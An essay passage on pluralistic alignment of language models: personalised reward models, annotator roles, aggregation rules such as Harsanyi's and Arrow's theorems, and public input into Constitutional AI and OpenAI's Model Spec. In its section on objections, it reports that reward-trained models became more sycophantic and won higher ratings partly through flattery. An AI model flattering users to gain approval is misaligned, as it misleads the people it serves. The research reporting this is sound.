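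The best of 24 reward models chose the right answer in 70% of pairs. The top score for picking the best of four answers was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen3-235B, a large language model asked to rank the answers, achieved that score but gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time. A much smaller dedicated reward model was almost as accurate and gave the same ranking 58% of the time.

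RMGAP tests steerable pluralism in an easy form, since the prompt describes what the user wants. Language models generated the prompts and the answers, and the preferences concern style. Zhou and Li also removed standard refusals from the safety items, so the scores are weak evidence of how a reward model trades helpfulness against caution.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models prefer answers that meet a particular user's criteria over answers written to avoid them. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the topic, and PAL scored between 49% and 51%. Neither result is a good measure of personalisation. By default, the general reward models were given no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user's criteria matched what most people would like. Human raters also found the answers that met the criteria somewhat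 more helpful in general. PAL was given only one question per user, though it depends on learning from several.

Putting a user's past choices in a model's prompt works less well than training a model on preference data. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports results on personalised versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Llama models acting as judges with the user's preference history in the prompt were right about 59% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 57% on PRISM. An ordinary reward model trained on the data reached 67% to 71% on Chatbot Arena and 63% on PRISM.

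### Objections to personal weights

The most practical objection is that few users will supply enough choices. Five comparisons made predictions worse, and even 225 didn't help on Community Alignment. Asking people what they want may be quicker, and they seem to prefer it. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from stated preferences or deliberate feedback at 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics or chat history at 53.

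Demographic shortcuts also risk stereotyping. Halpern and colleagues point to evidence that models told to speak for a group often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. In PRISM-X, models told only the user's demographics averaged a rating of 52, while those also given a summary of the user's past preferences averaged 59. Demographic descriptions lowered ratings partly by making answers shorter, which participants liked less, so the ratings alone don't prove that the answers were stereotyped. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using group labels to define whom a model should represent and to check the results, without assuming that a group has one typical view.

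A system that learns what each user rewards may also learn to flatter them. Both trained models in PRISM-X became more sycophantic than the other two models, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. Among answers of equal length, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. Flattery would account for only about 1 of the roughly 5 points that training added to ratings, and more specific answers for about 2. Kirk and colleagues measured the two trained models together, so the problem applies to learning from quick ratings in general, and the personalized model may be no worse than the other trained model.

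Some users would set the weight on caution to zero if they could. Letting people adjust style while keeping a minimum on caution is difficult when the dimensions are learned. Eldagla and colleagues explain that many different sets of dimensions give exactly the same predictions under their method, so no single coordinate means "caution" and a minimum on one of them would be arbitrary. A developer would need a separate safety score with its own fixed weight, and that same weight would apply to a nurse who has a good reason to want a blunt answer about doses.

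Halpern and colleagues suggest removing reward functions that disagree too often with the population, and prove that a well-calibrated set doesn't need them. The guarantee is weak at realistic error levels. If ε is 0.01 and even the best single function disagrees with a random annotator 20% of the time, one setting of the theorem would remove only functions that disagree more than 85% of the time, and would allow for such functions making up two-thirds of the set. A function that matched most people on everything except safety would easily avoid removal. The researchers also keep the set small because they worry that a separate model for every user would create echo chambers.

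Personal weights are less useful when an answer affects other people. If a chatbot helps moderate an online forum, the moderator's taste is a poor guide to what members should be allowed to post. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses personal reward models as a jury for such cases. A language model writes several candidate decisions, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place rankings. Freedman chose it because adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the result. As values change, new jurors answer a small set of questions, and the system fits only their weights.

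So far Freedman has tested this with simulated people from different centuries, whose moral values differed by design. In those tests, the choice of jurors and voting rule could change the outcome substantially. A jury fitted to real preference data may behave differently. If personal terms add as little as they did on PRISM and Community Alignment, the jurors will rank answers almost identically, and most voting rules will pick the same answer.

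## Who should set the weights when one answer must be given?

Personal weights don't help when a chatbot knows nothing about the person asking, or when it writes one notice for a whole town. Someone then has to decide whose weights to use. Annotators' choices can inform that decision, but how much they should count depends on the annotators' role.

### Three accounts of what annotators do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgment by rating thousands of answers as she would if she had the time. They may supply evidence about a fact, such as the safe daily dose of a painkiller, or about a community's views, such as whether most people find a word offensive. Or they may exercise authority on behalf of a population, like a small legislature, in which case the developer has reason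 to follow their decision even if she thinks it is mistaken.

The first three columns below summarise Coyne's argument, and the last applies it to users:

| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | When a gap between annotators and users is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Mostly error, so one label per pair will do | Never in itself |
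| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error, so one label per pair will do | Only if users are right more often |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Part of the finding, so the shares matter | Always, if the users are the community |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | A conflict to settle by a fair procedure | If the selection left some users out |

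In an earlier example, 78% of annotators chose the number of tablets, but only 48% of users would have. If the annotators were applying the developer's judgment, this gap is not a problem, and she should worry only about annotators who disagree with her. If the question is which answer gives the correct dose, the gap matters only if the annotators are wrong more often than users. If the annotators' choices are meant to estimate what users want, the figure is 30 points too high.

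On the authority account, how annotators are selected matters more than the weight they choose. A fairly drawn panel could make a decision many users dislike without any fault in the process. A pool with no wary people would lack authority even if its choices happened to match users' choices.

A developer can't consistently treat annotators both as stand-ins for her own judgment and as authorities. If she drops the ones who disagree with her, she removes the independence that gives them authority. Yet published projects often mix the two roles. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly for agreement with its researchers, and also told them to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Some annotators may have tried to follow company policy and others their own convictions. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain the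 low agreement between annotators.

His remedy is to collect separate judgments on separate questions. The developer could choose the tone, knowledgeable people could check the dose, and a sample of the community could say what is offensive. A representative panel could decide whether the model should take a stance on a disputed political question.

This still doesn't settle the painkiller case, because even if everyone agrees that the number of tablets is correct and the referral is safer, someone has to decide how much information to give up for how much safety. Coyne accepts that someone must weigh the separate judgments against one another, and says the choice between his three accounts then arises again.

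### Average, worst-off or product

Suppose a panel has to pick one answer for everyone. The even answer is worth 2 to each person, and the uneven answer is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. Half the population prefers each answer, so a reward model trained on comparisons would give both the same score. Three common rules for combining utilities give these results:

| Rule | Even answer | Uneven answer | Choice | What the uneven answer must be worth to the first half to win |
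|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2 | 2 | Tie | More than 3 |
| Worst-off group | 2 | 1 | Even | No amount is enough |
| Product of the two halves' utilities | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Even | More than 4 |

All three are special cases of one formula, which Ding and colleagues used to share out a budget for human labels:

maximise Σ wᵢ · uᵢ^ρ / ρ, with log uᵢ in place of uᵢ^ρ / ρ when ρ = 0

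uᵢ is person i's utility, which must be positive, and wᵢ is that person's weight. In their paper, utility measures how accurately the training labels represent someone, but the formula also works when utility measures the value of an answer. With equal weights, ρ = 1 gives the average rule. At ρ = 0, the formula adds the logarithms of people's utilities, which ranks answers by the product of those utilities. As ρ becomes very negative, the formula approaches the worst-off rule.

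In the example, the uneven answer must be worth more than 3.34 to the first half if ρ is 0.5, and more than 5.83 if ρ is −0.5. At ρ = −1 or below, no gain to the first half can make up for the second half losing one point. Ding and colleagues ran their main tests at ρ = 1 and ρ = −5, which are very different moral positions.

The rules also need different information about people. Suppose the second half rates everything on a scale twice as large, so that the even answer is worth 4 to them and the uneven one 2. They still prefer the same answer, but the averages, which were tied, are now 3 for the even answer and 2.5 for the uneven one. To use the average, a developer has to know that a gain of one point for one person matters as much as a loss of one point for another. The product rule doesn't need this, because doubling someone's utilities doubles the product for both answers and leaves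 their ranking the same.

Suppose instead that the second half adds 2 points to every score, making the even answer worth 4 to them and the uneven one 3. The averages still tie at 3, but the products are now 8 and 9 and the lowest utilities are 2 and 3, so the product rule and the worst-off rule both switch to the uneven answer. The product rule therefore requires a meaningful zero for each person, such as the value of getting no answer, and the worst-off rule requires a way to tell who is actually worse off.

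Preference comparisons don't measure how much each person has at stake, as the earlier results on average utility showed. Even if a person makes the same comparison many times, her choices show only how consistently she chooses. A developer who treats consistency as strength of preference gives careful readers more influence than distracted ones, who may have more at stake.

### What Harsanyi's and Arrow's theorems leave open

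The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. He considered risky prospects, and a language model's policy is one, because it gives each possible answer a probability. His theorem has three conditions:

- Each person ranks prospects by their expected utility.
- The group's ranking also follows some expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

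The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. By the third condition, the group's utility for a prospect depends only on each person's expected utility from it. Tossing a coin between two prospects gives each person the average of her utilities for the two, and it must also give the group the average of its utilities for them. Only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this requirement for every possible coin toss.

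The product rule violates Harsanyi's second condition. The uneven answer is worth 3 to the first half of the readers and 1 to the second, and its mirror image is worth 1 and 3, so each has a product of 3. A coin toss between them gives everyone an expected utility of 2, for a product of 4. The group would therefore value the toss more than either of its possible results, which the condition forbids. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer the toss because it gives everyone a fair chance. His objection is stronger for a chatbot that answers thousands of people separately than for the town's single notice, which will leave half the readers with 1 whichever way the coin falls.

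The theorem also doesn't say what the weights are. If the two halves have weights w₁ and w₂, the uneven answer wins when

3w₁ + w₂ > 2w₁ + 2w₂

which is true whenever w₁ is larger than w₂. Harsanyi's conditions allow either result. Requiring the group to follow every unanimous preference makes the weights positive but doesn't fix their size. "Equal weights" isn't even a definite instruction until someone has chosen a common scale, because doubling a person's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's ranking unchanged.

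Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, shows that no rule that uses only people's rankings of three or more answers to produce a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, and it must follow unanimous preferences. The group's ranking of any two answers must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence. Finally, no one person can always get her way.

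Majority voting on each pair meets all but the first, because it produces no ranking when there is a Condorcet cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. In the earlier example with near-duplicates, adding B′ moved B above A although nobody had changed their mind about A or B. Standard reward model training therefore also violates independence, usually without anyone having chosen this deliberately.

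But Arrow's theorem doesn't show that using a single score is always unfair. With only two answers, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. It also works if people disagree only about length and each person likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal length in either direction, because majority preferences then can't form a cycle. The theorem doesn't apply to a lottery over answers, which isn't a ranking, or to a rule that can compare utilities between people. With such comparisons, adding up utilities satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions, and the comparison between the even and uneven answers depends only on people's utilities for those two. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless those strengths can be compared between people.

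Neither Arrow's theorem nor Harsanyi's determines the weights. Given Arrow's theorem, the developer must either give up one of his conditions or compare people's utilities. Under Harsanyi's, she should add up those utilities, but someone must first decide how much each person's count.

### Asking the public for principles

Written principles make some of these decisions visible. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a language model judges answers by a list of principles instead of relying on annotators for every comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that the list still has to combine people's views, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict.

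For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults in 2023 to help write a list of principles for training a language model. Participants proposed principles on the online platform Polis and voted on each other's. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, and rewrote them for training. About half of the list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A small model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's list, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

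Anthropic built both models for research and kept the final say over its products. It did later add a principle about disability from this exercise to the list it used for Claude. Coyne thinks the method probably combines authority with evidence, because a representative group picks the principles and the language model supplies evidence about what they mean in particular cases.

The rule for choosing statements selected for broad agreement. This favours principles that few people oppose, such as being honest, but tends to remove those that would help decide between two good things when they conflict. For example, one statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made the final list because the groups of voters disagreed.

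OpenAI instead asked people to rank concrete answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey about its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people who could read English took part across 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec.

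Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Spec because the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Ranking the answers again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from it.

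LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises what OpenAI did with the main proposals. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed another change participants had supported, which would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

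OpenAI's internal reviewers made these decisions, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. As OpenAI acknowledges, participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, for instance without weighing erotica against children's safety. The survey is therefore better evidence of which answers people like than of how they would trade one principle for another. *CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), pairs contested prompts with explicit rubrics so that others can inspect why a crowd preferred an answer. Scores based on these rubrics predicted human rankings that the researchers had held back.

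### A published text and its limits

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many edits. Some rules are fixed limits, while others, such as a rule about tone, are defaults that users or developers can override.

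The October 2026 revision organises the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also removes most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask for a particular political perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about her preferences. The revision thus lets personal preferences shape style while keeping a shared default on contested questions. Coyne also treats style separately, but would leave it to the developer.

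OpenAI still writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged. The rule about controlling side effects moved from the highest level to one that users can override. He points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases.

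This is a serious weakness in a document about trade-offs. For the painkiller question, minimising harm may favour giving the referral, while human agency and faithfulness to the user's intent favour stating the number of tablets. If the text gives no example close enough to settle it, the weights will come from training. Even clear rules don't fully determine behaviour. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests can measure compliance only where the evaluators have decided what the Spec requires.

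### Letting learned preferences vote

Surveys and written principles come before a model answers anyone. Freedman's 2026 proposal would add a vote while the model is answering, using the jury of personal reward models described in the last section.

The simulated jurors in Freedman's test came from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each had weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality, authority and purity. The system learned weights from 20 comparisons per juror, and these put 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the right order. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules.

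When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With a jury drawn equally from all three centuries, they agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, instant-runoff voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often chose the 20th-century jury's. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors ranked the answers much more alike than the others did, so their first-place votes went to a single answer. The choice between reasonable voting rules could therefore determine whether a like-minded third of the jury gets its favourite answer.

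The system also drops its oldest jurors as new ones join. If the jury covers ω periods and the population's weights shift by at most δ in each, Freedman proves that using older jurors adds at most

(ω − 1) · δ / 2

to the distance between the jury's weights and the population's. With five periods and a shift of 0.02 per period, this is 0.04. Covering fewer periods makes the jury more up to date but also smaller, which increases the error due to chance. The full bound also includes errors in estimating each juror's weights. A small distance doesn't guarantee the right decision, because a slight difference in weights can tip a close vote.

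The proposal changes only which candidate answer the system returns, without training a new policy. Its operator chooses the jurors, the candidates and the voting rule. Freedman counts this control as an advantage because outsiders can inspect each choice, but an operator who tried several rules before announcing one could also choose the winner. The system predicts how each juror would vote on answers she has never seen, rather than having her vote herself. These predictions fit Coyne's account of evidence better than his account of authority, unless the juror has agreed to let them count as her vote.

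### Should developers or the public decide?

One argument for letting developers set the weights is that they can be held responsible. If a chatbot's advice hurts someone, the company that set the weights is clearly answerable, whereas if a thousand anonymous annotators set them, there could be no one to blame. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak to people, which matters most for style. Developers may also see dangers that a member of the public judging one prompt would miss. For example, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, while the survey asked people only about individual answers.

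The argument for deferring to experts is strongest on questions of fact. A pharmacist knows better than a random citizen how many tablets are dangerous. But her training doesn't settle how much inconvenience to impose on many careful users to protect a few careless ones. OpenAI similarly says of its models that intelligence alone doesn't determine the right trade-offs between values. If reasonable people would still disagree after hearing all the facts, a small group of designers has no special claim to decide for everyone. Coyne warns that letting them do so risks elitism and paternalism.

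Defenders of developers can reply that the public's answers are often hasty, but that is a reason to give a panel more time and better information, including the risks that OpenAI's reviewers discussed among themselves, before concluding that the public can't judge. Delegating decisions also doesn't have to end a developer's responsibility. Governments remain responsible for setting up the independent agencies they delegate to, and a developer could likewise delegate a defined set of defaults while keeping firm limits on dangerous help.

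Which public should decide is a harder question. A panel of Americans has no obvious authority over users in India, and a panel of English readers leaves out many of the model's users. Even a perfectly representative panel can outvote the same minority every time. Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept majority rule if they win on other issues, but a group with unusual needs, like the low-income students in the earlier example, could lose repeatedly. To protect such a group, a panel would have to give it extra weight or use a rule closer to the worst-off rule, and the panel would need a procedure for choosing that rule.

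Neither company's exercise gave the public authority in Coyne's sense, which requires the developer to accept in advance that the panel's decision will count even when she disagrees. In October 2025, less than two months after postponing the change on erotica, OpenAI said it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). But permitting something is also a decision about weights, and OpenAI decided both to wait and to go ahead.

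Companies that don't want to be bound by a panel's vote could still make their choices easier to challenge. They could publish the panel's questions and voting rule before anyone votes, and explain each case in which they overrule the result. OpenAI explained why it overruled the result on tailored political content, so critics can see that the restriction was the company's choice and argue with its reasons. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that little independent guidance exists for writing these documents.
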